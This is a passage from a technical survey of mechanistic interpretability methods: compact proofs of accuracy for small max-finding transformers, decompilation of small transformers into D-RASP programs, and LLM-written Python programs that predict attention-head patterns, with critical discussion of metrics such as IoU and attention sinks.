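This gives the minimum advantage in attention that the largest number has over any smaller one. In effect, the proof assumes that the unexplained part always does as much damage as its bound allows. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, in contrast to zero or mean ablation.

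Adding the separate worst cases of several parts can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes 10 for some number and $-10$ for another, and a second part contributes $-10$ and 10 for the same two numbers. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate minimums gives $-20$. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums. For the basic sub-cubic proof, this raised the average guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

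### Length, tightness and understanding

They compared 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic ones. The sub-cubic strategies combine ten ways to bound the remainder in the attention scores with five ways to handle $D$, each with or without the averaging step. The table shows mean results over the 151 networks with $K=4$.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
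|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores split | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with the cheapest bounds on the remainder | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the proven accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. Attempts to reduce the computation further lower the bound much more. Splitting the attention scores does not save operations at this network size, but the number of operations grows more slowly as networks get larger.

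The proofs also work for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks with $K$ equal to 5, 10 or 20. The cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in less than two minutes. For $K=20$, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, so they used samples to estimate the true accuracy at about 99.5%.

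The paper measures how much a proof leaves to direct checking by its number of unexplained dimensions. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 logits for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers in total. The cubic proof needs only the smaller tables inside the network. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that shortening a proof requires understanding the network.

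Shorter proofs also give weaker bounds, so across all strategies, more understanding goes with weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a simpler description leaves out more of the network. To separate the quality of an explanation from its simplicity, they compared different networks under the same proof strategy. Guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the structured part alone. In the clearest case, the ratio of the two largest singular values explained 41% of the variation in tightness. For longer sequences, it explained between 22% and 42%.

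This result is partly built into the method, because that strategy calculates its bound from the size of the remainder, so a larger remainder should weaken the guarantee. Still, it shows that the score responds to a known flaw in an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, where the bound measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

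The proofs test some parts of the readable account more thoroughly than others. The sub-cubic proofs with split scores depend on the claim that attention rises with the size of the number, but the cubic proof hardly uses this claim because it looks up the scores directly. All the proofs calculate the full table $C$ instead of using a compact description of copying, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound $C$ with less computation.

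### Remainders that compound

The main obstacle is that small errors without known structure can lead to enormous bounds. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, one each for the query-side embedding, the queries, the keys and the key-side embedding. Gross and colleagues removed the largest components from each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. They then had to find a bound $\varepsilon$ on the product of the four remainders without the computation needed to multiply them out.

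In the network they examined most closely, the true value of $\varepsilon$ was 1.85. The structured part changes by about 7 from one number to the next, so the true remainder is worth about a quarter of a step. The available bounds are much larger:

| How to obtain $\varepsilon$ | Value | Equivalent steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and compare entries | 1.85 | 0.3 |
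| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the row differences through all four remainders | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply their Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four remainders these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is an upper bound on how much the four matrices can stretch a vector in sequence, reached only if each matrix stretches the vector as much as possible and outputs it in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Matrices that look like noise almost never align this way, but proving that they don't requires knowing some structure in them or multiplying them out. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, takes less computation but gives an even looser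 bound.

If the error is worth 14 steps, a proof can cover only sequences in which the largest number exceeds the second largest by at least 14. About 39% of random sequences of four numbers meet this condition, which is roughly in line with the 31.6% accuracy that proofs guarantee when they use the bounds that take the least computation. If the error is worth 390 steps, a proof can't cover any sequences, because the numbers only go up to 63.

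A better method, which compares entries within each row and multiplies some of the matrices first, lowered the bound to 5.67, less than one step. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why errors don't add up. If so, even a very good surrogate would not yield a good short proof. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that assume unexplained errors behave typically.

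### Proofs for other networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare two rival explanations of how 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, learned to combine reorderings of five objects. Each explanation gives an idealized version of the network, which serves as a surrogate. A program computes how far the surrogate's logit for the correct answer exceeds its other logits, and bounds how much the surrogate's logits can differ from the original's. If the margin is large enough relative to that bound, the original must also answer correctly.

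One explanation never gave a useful guarantee, because the possible difference was always too large. The other guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee deviated from the explanation in specific ways. A 0% guarantee alone does not show that an explanation is wrong, since the bound may be loose, but here it pointed to real differences that the networks' accuracy would not have revealed.

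Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, added a feed-forward layer, which the largest-number networks lack. Their one-layer transformers have constant attention and add numbers modulo 59. Earlier accounts described what this layer receives and produces, but had to run every input to confirm it. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

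$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $k$ is one of the network's frequencies, and $c$ is a candidate answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the sum approximates a cosine that peaks at the correct answer. Checking each neuron once is enough to bound the total error, without running the network on every pair of inputs.

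In their main network, the proven upper bound on relative error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Any bound under 100% counts as non-vacuous, which is a low bar because a naive bound already gives 85%. They trained 151 networks and examined the 100 whose neurons all had matching input and output frequencies. Where the actual errors were small, the median bound was 40%. These figures measure the error of an approximation inside one layer, not the accuracy of the network.

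For language models, writing a proof by hand for each network is impractical. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could instead build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with the same set of features. The error bound at layer $l$ has the form

$$\varepsilon_l=L_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

where $L_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can stretch a difference between two inputs and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. With $L_l=2$ and $\delta_l=0.1$ at every layer, a bound that starts at zero reaches 102 after ten layers. On TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful bounds within single feed-forward layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model.

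A more modest goal is to prove something about inputs close to a single example. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much attention can change when the input changes slightly. For instance, the bounds can certify that the same few positions still receive the most attention. This can confirm that an observed attention pattern is not specific to one exact input, but the guarantee does not cover inputs further away.

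### What a proof covers and what a sample covers

The surrogate rule "output the largest number" is always right, so it agrees with the network exactly when the network is right. Any guaranteed accuracy for the network is therefore also a guaranteed match accuracy for the rule. The cubic proof shows that the rule matches an average network on at least 95.3% of all sequences. It cannot show that the rule explains the network's mistakes, because the rule never makes any.

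Random sampling gives a much better estimate than the proof, with very little effort. If a network gets 3,000 random sequences right, its accuracy is above 99.9% with 95% confidence. But the proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network cannot fail. Reweighting these groups gives a new guarantee for a different mix of the same inputs, whereas a sample from the old mix may contain few of the inputs that now matter.

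A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still leaves about 790,000 sequences that the model might get wrong, and an adversary could look for errors among them. The guarantee also covers only sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the proof treats the computer's arithmetic as exact. The larger restriction is that the theorem needs a precise definition of a correct answer. Such a definition is easy to give for the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for most of what a language model writes.

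The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, now compares explanations directly with sampling. Its researchers try to estimate a network's performance from its weights instead of from sampled inputs, without the certainty of a proof. The center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for testing such methods, includes a 432-parameter recurrent network that finds the second-largest number in a list. The center would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of random sampling on this network with the same amount of computation.

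These estimates do not require a readable surrogate. In *Competing with sampling*, the center allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to calculate how the network will perform.

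## Translating small transformers into short programs

Unlike the Alignment Research Center, Huang and colleagues look for explanations short enough to read, and they measure how well these match the network without proving anything about it. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on 28 artificial tasks, such as copying or sorting a sequence, and turned the networks for 17 of them into programs. They call this decompilation, the usual term for recovering readable code from compiled software.

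### RASP and D-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program starts from the input symbols and their positions, then repeatedly selects which positions each position should draw on and combines the information at those positions. The longest chain of steps determines how many layers an equivalent transformer needs, and the number of selections that run in parallel determines how many heads it needs per layer. A compiler called Tracr, described in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), converts RASP programs into transformer weights.

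Translating weights into a program is harder than the reverse, because a trained network may solve a task differently from the program a person would write. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav compared the attention in their programs with that of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied and was only partial for reversing a string. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid the problem by constraining the transformer during training so that they can convert it into code. Huang and colleagues instead wanted a method for transformers trained without such constraints.

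Their dialect, Decompiled RASP or D-RASP, has two initial variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a vector with a 1 for the symbol there and zeros elsewhere, and `pos` does the same for the position number. Four operations build everything else:

- `select` takes a query variable, a key variable and a table, and gives a score to each pair of positions. It can also score the keys alone.
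- `aggregate` adds up one or more sets of scores, applies a softmax and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions with the resulting weights.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.
- `project` turns a variable into logits.

Unlike the original RASP, D-RASP uses the softmax, so it can reproduce a head that spreads its attention unevenly over many positions.

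### The exact translation

Consider a transformer with one layer and one head. Write $t_i$ and $p_i$ for the `token` and `pos` vectors at position $i$, and $E$ and $P$ for the matrices that embed them. The residual stream starts as $Et_i+Pp_i$. With query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$, the head's score for how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$ is

$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^{\top}Q^{\top}K\,(Et_j+Pp_j)$$

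Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes one `select` operation:

| Query and key | Term | Example of what the table can express |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol and symbol | $t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_j$ | Attend to copies of the current symbol |
| Symbol and position | $t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KP)\,p_j$ | From a separator, attend to early positions |
| Position and symbol | $p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_j$ | From late positions, attend to a separator |
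| Position and position | $p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}Q^{\top}KP)\,p_j$ | Attend to the previous position |

The products in brackets are tables whose rows and columns stand for symbols or positions, so a person can read individual entries. Gross and colleagues derived tables in the same way for their network that finds the largest number. A table's size depends on the vocabulary and the maximum input length, and is the same whether the network's vectors have 16 entries or 256.

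The program also splits the head's output into two variables. One `aggregate` computes the share of attention that falls on each symbol, and another computes the share that falls on each position. The original output is a fixed linear function of these two variables. The rest of the 13-line program consists of an `element_wise_op` for the feed-forward layer, five `project` operations and a final softmax.

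Layer normalization would prevent the four terms from contributing independently, because the standard deviation it divides by depends on the symbol and the position together. The exact translation therefore assumes that a constant can replace the division with a negligible effect on the output, so that the tables can absorb it. Huang and colleagues note that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance, but they have to test whether a particular small network satisfies it.

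The program grows exponentially with depth because every head passes on an averaged copy of each variable it receives. With four heads, the two initial variables become ten, the original two plus eight averages. Splitting the feed-forward layer into one function per variable, which helps with interpretation later, doubles the count to 20. The second layer starts with 20 variables, the third with 200 and the fourth with 2,000. Each head also needs a `select` for every pair of variables, or four million per head in the fourth layer. A one-layer network with four heads translates into 56 lines, and a four-layer one into 16,201,616.

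### Pruning and naming

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection between parts of the network. While the gates are training, each one mixes the real signal with a learned constant vector, which is the same for every input and position. Training adjusts gates and constants together to minimize

$$\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{pruned}})+\lambda\times(\text{expected number of connections})$$

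Training minimizes the average divergence between the two models' predictions plus a penalty for long programs. When a gate closes, a constant permanently replaces the signal. Training searches for the constant that does the least damage, which is nearly the opposite of Gross and colleagues' pessimal ablation. It also finds the constants that replace layer normalization.

The method avoids writing out the 16 million lines by first pruning connections between whole heads and feed-forward layers. It then expands the remaining connections into separate paths and finally prunes individual query-key interactions.

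Where possible, the method also splits each feed-forward layer into functions of a single variable. These functions are new networks trained to reproduce the original model's outputs, so this part of the program is not derived directly from the original weights.

The remaining tables and functions contain many numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace them with primitives, which are simple, named operations with fixed meanings, taken from a library. For tables, these include "same symbol", "previous position", "every third position" and "start marker". For feed-forward functions, one primitive leaves the input unchanged, and another sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. If no primitive works for a table, they push its entries toward zero and whole numbers. If none works for a function, they inspect which inputs lead to which outputs.

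Different values of $\lambda$ give different programs for the same network, and shorter programs generally match it less well. Huang and colleagues select the shortest program that reaches 90% match accuracy, and count decompilation as failed if none does. Readers can compare programs from different pruning runs on a companion website, *Decompiling Transformers*.

### Copying a three-letter string

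One of the networks copies strings in which no symbol occurs twice. It has two layers with one head each. With more descriptive variable names than the original's, its program is:

```
1. look_back  = select(query: pos, key: pos, table: previous position)
2. previous   = aggregate(look_back, token)
3. match      = select(query: token, key: previous, table: same symbol)
4. following  = aggregate(match, token)
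5. scores     = project(following, table: same symbol)
6. default    = project(constant favoring the end marker)
7. prediction = softmax(scores + default)
```

The start, separator and end markers are special cases. Line 3 matches the separator to positions where `previous` is the start marker, and in line 5 the markers contribute nothing to the scores.

Suppose the input is "cat" between a start marker and a separator. After line 2, each position stores the symbol before it. The first position has nothing before it, so it can only store its own symbol. The last three columns show the copy as the network writes it.

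| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | c | a | t | separator | c | a | t |
| `previous` | start | start | c | a | t | separator | c | a |

The program then produces the copy one symbol at a time:

1. At the separator, it looks for positions where `previous` is the start marker and finds positions 0 and 1. `following` is half start marker and half "c". The marker contributes nothing, so the program predicts "c".
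2. At the new "c", it looks for a position where `previous` is "c". This is position 2, which contains "a", so it predicts "a".
3. At the new "a", it finds position 3 and predicts "t".
4. At the new "t", it finds position 4, which contains the separator. No symbol gets a score in line 5, so the small constant in line 6 decides, and the program predicts the end marker.

Lines 1 to 4 implement an induction head. The symbols must be unique because, in a string like "abac", the program would find both "b" and "c" after an "a" and give them equal scores.

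A network must match the last two symbols to copy strings in which symbols can repeat but pairs of symbols cannot. Huang and colleagues decompiled one such network at two points in training. After 3,300 steps, its program matched the two symbols separately and added the scores. By the end of training, a feed-forward layer combined three neighboring symbols into one variable, and attention matched on that variable. The network copied more than 99% of the longest strings correctly at both points, so the change in mechanism could not be detected from its accuracy.

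### Counting letters, sorting and matching brackets

The program for finding the most frequent letter has three lines. It averages `token` with equal weights to get each symbol's share of the input, uses the letters' shares as scores, and predicts the letter with the highest score. For "obro", with the two markers included, "o" has a share of 2/6 and the other letters 1/6 each. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations, both of networks trained on this task, shrink to this program.

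A one-layer network sorts numbers by repeatedly finding the next larger one. Its attention table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly above the current one. If the input is 10, 15, 4, 9 and the network has just written 9, most of the attention goes to 10 and some to 15. A feed-forward function then keeps only the largest share, so the program predicts 10. The separator attends to the smallest number, which starts the sorted list. No number is larger than 15, so attention at 15 spreads widely, and the function turns this pattern into the end marker.

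The bracket program handles one type of bracket, nested up to four deep, and gives every symbol that could legally come next. It too averages `token` with equal weights. The shares alone do not give the depth, because they shrink as the string grows. But each string has exactly one start marker, whose share serves as a unit of measurement. After `(()`, the start marker has a share of 1/4, opening brackets have 1/2 and closing brackets 1/4. The difference between the brackets is 1/4, or one unit, so the depth is 1. A feed-forward function then applies three rules:

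- Another opening bracket can follow if the difference is less than four units.
- A closing bracket can follow if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string can end if the two shares are equal.

The networks for depths 2 and 12 use more complicated versions. Their heads give opening and closing brackets unequal weights, and other parts of the program compensate. The program for depth 12 has 14 lines.

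### Short programs and longer inputs

Researchers had already linked programs like these to length generalization, which is good performance on inputs longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalize this way on the tasks that simple programs in a restricted form of RASP can solve. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). The learner considers the transformers that accept up to $n$ tokens and are correct on every input up to length $n/2$, and picks one that is nearly as simple as possible. Simplicity depends on the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights.

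Suppose a sufficiently simple algorithm solves the task at every length. The complexity limit then leaves the learner finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one fails at some length. Once $n/2$ exceeds all of those lengths, the learner has ruled out every wrong algorithm, so its choice is correct up to length $n$.

The proof covers tasks with a program in C-RASP, a dialect that counts earlier positions with some property and adds, subtracts and compares the counts. C-RASP programs can easily track bracket depth, but they can't copy arbitrary strings, because the information they can carry from the first half of an input to the second grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Huang, Yang and colleagues also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four.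 Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to 150 symbols on the 13 languages with programs, but failed to on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same trends across random seeds.

These results describe what the networks can do but don't establish whether they work anything like the programs. Decompilation tests this more directly. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP when it excludes `pos`, rounds its values and has some restrictions on its tables.

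### Which networks they could decompile

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained networks with 1, 2 or 4 layers and up to 4 heads per layer on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and kept the one that generalized best. They count a network as generalizing if it is correct on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

| Tasks | Generalized, decompiled | Generalized, not decompiled | Did not generalize, not decompiled |
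|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which the transformers did not generalize to longer inputs were copying with repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether the number of ones is even).

Results also differed between networks trained on the same task. A four-layer network learned to copy strings of unique symbols perfectly up to 50 tokens but copied none correctly above 100 tokens, and attempts to decompile it failed. The two-layer network that was decompiled into the "cat" program copied 99% of strings longer than 100 tokens correctly. The difference must lie in what the networks had learned, since their task was the same.

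Ten networks with different random seeds were trained for each of the eight decompiled tasks to check how much the results depended on chance. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups differed slightly. For three interleaved majority votes, none of the ten networks generalized, but two could be decompiled. For copying with unique pairs, all ten generalized, but only seven could be decompiled. The totals for each task imply that at least six networks generalized but could not be decompiled, or the reverse.

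When decompilation worked, the programs were often similar across seeds. All ten networks trained on the most-frequent-letter task gave the same program, although pruning had left them with seven different sets of connections. Seven networks trained on the copying task gave three different programs.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues conclude that networks that generalize tend to be more interpretable. They think networks that fail on longer inputs probably rely on heuristics that can't be written as a short program, so they attribute a failed decompilation to the network rather than to the method.

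Part of the link follows from the measure of success. The test inputs are spread evenly over lengths up to 150. The four-layer copying network copied 100% of inputs correctly up to length 50, 8% between 51 and 100, and none above that. A program that always copies correctly would therefore match the network on only about 36% of inputs. To match it on 90%, a program would have to reproduce its errors on unfamiliar lengths, which may follow no simple rule even if the network does something simple on short inputs.

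Huang and colleagues tested this possibility on six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly above 100. They repeated the pruning but measured match accuracy only on lengths up to 50, and three of the six now passed. The other three still had match accuracies near zero once constants replaced layer normalization, so erratic behavior at longer lengths does not explain their failure. Even where this works, the program does not explain why the network fails on longer inputs, because it stops matching the network there.

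The five formal languages in the middle column of the table are a bigger problem for the claim. Decompilation failed for all five, even though their networks were 100% accurate in every length range. The other three failures among formal languages came from the only three networks that did not generalize. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the 17 languages, they would have included all three of those networks about 8% of the time. The same calculation for the algorithmic tasks gives 0.6%, so most of the evidence for the claim comes from those tasks.

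Brackets nested up to three deep are one of the five. Changing four units to three in the first rule of the depth-4 program would solve this task, so a short program exists. The network may have learned something else, or the method may have missed the program. C-RASP programs exist for 13 of the 17 languages, so at least four have a known program that decompilation did not recover.

In all five cases, layer normalization was the obstacle. Huang and colleagues argue that their assumption about it does little harm, because the assumption tends to hold for networks that generalize. But normalization can be part of a readable algorithm, as in Hagiwara's hand-built regression network, which uses it to divide. To check whether the failed networks contained simple programs that their method had missed, Huang and colleagues pruned them again with the original normalization in place. Most still needed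 a large share of their connections to reach 90%. This is reasonable evidence that these networks are harder to simplify by this kind of pruning.

One of the five failures fits the theory well. In a version of the flip-flop task, a string is valid if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so the network has to ignore any number of 2s. No C-RASP program exists for this language, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) cites this to explain why transformers keep making errors on flip-flop tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that their network looked perfect because they had not designed especially hard test strings. If so, the failed decompilation was a sign of a weakness that did not show up in the accuracy figures.

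### The threshold and the final code

Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold "based on common sense". The threshold affects both which networks pass and which programs they report. Because they select the shortest program above the threshold, many programs score close to it. After pruning, match accuracy was 92% for copying, for three interleaved majority votes and for depth-12 brackets. A stricter threshold would favor longer programs and might exclude some networks.

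In the published programs, tables and functions have also been replaced. Average match accuracy was 93% after the first stage of pruning and 95% at the end. However, each replacement only has to preserve most of the pruned program's score, and two published programs finished below 90%. One for interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80%, and one for counting upward from one number to another fell from 94% to 86%. Other networks trained on these tasks gave final programs with 97% and 92%.

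The figures for the copying program are hard to reconcile. The original network was right on at least 99% of strings in each length range, and the final program is reported as 100% accurate. If both were tested on the same strings, they would have to agree on at least 98% of them, but the reported match accuracy is 94%. Either the figures come from different test conditions or one of them is wrong.

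Much of the final code still needs a person to interpret it. Named primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward functions. Huang and colleagues inferred the three rules for depth-4 brackets, for example, from sample inputs and outputs of a trained function. The program's 99% match accuracy applies to that function, not to the rules as written. Because the network is right at least 98% of the time in each length range, any correct method would match it that often, including these rules.

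The better evidence for the counting account is the structure that remains after pruning. The function receives only the symbols' shares, not their order, so it must compute its output from those shares. This is an advantage over a rule guessed from a network's behavior. The pruned network still gives almost the same answers as the full one, so counting is enough to reproduce them closely, although the full network may also contain other mechanisms that pruning removed as unnecessary.

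### Position encodings and language models

All the networks use absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own learned vector. Most current language models encode positions in other ways. Huang and colleagues chose absolute embeddings because the theory of length generalization is most developed for them. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the C-RASP guarantees cover transformers with absolute position embeddings or no position embeddings, and hold only under an idealized learning model.

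Huang and colleagues add that many of their programs do not use `pos`. These include the programs for the most frequent letter and for depth-4 brackets, which do not depend on how a network encodes position. Other programs depend on it heavily. For example, one network recognizes strings with an even number of a's by looking up the position number of the start marker and checking whether the current position is an even distance away. A network with another encoding would have to do this differently, and the translation would need new initial variables.

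Each network also learned only a single task with exact rules, and the largest had four layers. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, which has to handle grammar, facts and many kinds of problems at once, but they suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular subtasks. Induction heads are the best evidence so far, since they work like the copying program and researchers have found them in real language models.

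## Python programs in place of attention heads

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues produce programs for attention heads in full language models. The largest is Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters and 672 heads. A second language model writes the programs, and each program is meant to predict a head's attention patterns for new sentences from the text alone.

### From recorded patterns to a program

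The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and record each head's attention patterns.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and summarize them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The prompt lists example sentences and, for each one, pairs of tokens with the weight between them.
3. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a function that reproduces the pattern. The function can use standard tools for parsing sentences. If it doesn't run, it scores zero.
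4. Show the language model where the function's predictions were best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version scores higher on stories held back for this purpose.
5. Compare the head with the programs written for all the other heads in the same model, and use the one that fits best.

One prompt describes a head in GPT-2's first layer. In an 11-token sentence, most tokens put more than 96% of their attention on themselves. One of the few exceptions is the final period, which puts 2% on an earlier exclamation mark. The obvious program for this head makes every token attend to itself.

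Many heads in language models attend mostly to the first token instead. As a function, that rule takes a few lines:

```python
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1      # every row puts all its weight on the first token
    return tokens, A
```

Other programs use grammar. One in *ViewLLM*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, parses the sentence and divides each word's attention equally among the words it depends on and the words that depend on it. Another directs attention to upcoming punctuation, which is possible in BERT but not in GPT-type models, where tokens cannot attend to later ones.

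The final library has one program for each of the 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B. It came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150 in model usage.

### The program replaces only the attention pattern

A program's predicted attention pattern $\hat A$ replaces the head's real one, while the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ still determine what the head copies. The same program would therefore fit two heads that both attend to the previous token, even if one copies the token's identity and the other copies its position.

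The division of labor also makes substitution easier, because the values supply the model's knowledge about words and a program for one head does not have to reproduce any of it.

### Intersection-over-union

Hayes and colleagues use the same score to choose programs and to report how well they fit:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

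Intersection-over-union (IoU) is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if they never put weight on the same position. Take a text of three tokens and a head with these attention weights:

| Position | Real head | "Attend to the first token" | Sum of minimums | Sum of maximums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

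The score is $2.7/3.3$, or about 0.82, although the program misses everything the head does apart from attending to the first token.

Since every row sums to one, the minimums and maximums of a row always add up to two. If $s$ is the average share of attention that the program puts in the right place, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{s}{2-s}$$

In the example $s$ is 0.9. An IoU of 0.5 means that two thirds of the attention is in the right place, so the score is stricter than it looks. But it weights all attention equally. The first-token program also scores 0.82 on a head that attends only to the first token at nine positions out of ten and only to some other token at the tenth. It gets that score even if the head matters to the network's output only at the tenth position, where the program is wrong.

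### How closely the programs fit

The table shows mean IoU over all heads. "Own program" is the program written for each head, and "best program" is the highest-scoring one in the library.

| Model | Own program (appendix) | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | not tested | not tested | 0.79 |

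The appendix and the main text give means that differ by seven or eight points for what appears to be the same quantity, and Hayes and colleagues do not explain the gap. The results for Llama are also hard to reconcile, because its mean is the highest of the three, yet the appendix describes its scores as generally moderate, compared with high-confidence matches in GPT-2. TinyLlama fits better than GPT-2 in both sets of figures, so that comparison is more reliable than any single number.

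In every model, the best programs clearly beat three simple baselines: equal attention to all available tokens, attention to a random token in each row, and attention to one random token throughout. The programs fit BERT worst, scoring low on most of its heads. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to BERT's two-way attention, which lets each token attend to more positions. The causal mask in the other models also raises their scores, because the first token can only attend to itself. Every valid program therefore gets the first row right, and in an 11-token sentence that row is 9% of the total attention weight.

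Hayes and colleagues suggest that fit improves with model size because heads in larger models are more specialized. A less interesting explanation is that more of these heads attend mostly to the first token, a pattern that is easy to predict. The three baselines do not test this explanation, because none of them always chooses the first token.

### Heads that rest on the first token

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) highlighted the pattern. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first one in all but the two bottom layers. A token that attracts heavy attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the average weight on the first token in texts of 64 tokens exceeded 0.3 for 77% of heads in GPT2-XL,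 a larger version of GPT-2, and 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B.

However, a threshold of 0.3 is low. The first-token program would get an IoU of only $0.3/1.7$, or 0.18, on a head with exactly that average weight on the first token, and 0.33 on a head that gives half its attention to the first token. The average weight would have to be 0.88 for the first-token rule alone to reach Llama's reported mean of 0.79. So the sink could account for a large part of the fit without accounting for all of it.

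Heads attend to the first token because the softmax forces each row of attention weights to sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. Gu and colleagues show that the first token's key attracts attention while its value is much smaller than other tokens' values, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. These attention sinks did not appear when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that does not make the weights sum to one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) adds that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. Sinks form on the first token even when training texts have no special start marker.

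The IoU is a misleading measure of what a head contributes when the first token's value is small. Suppose the values in the example above are the single numbers 0.1, 4 and 6 for the first, second and third tokens. At position 3 the real head outputs $0.8\times0.1+0.1\times4+0.1\times6=1.08$. The first-token program outputs 0.1, and deleting the head gives 0. The program places 80% of the attention correctly at this position but loses over 90% of the output, so its effect is almost the same as deleting the head.

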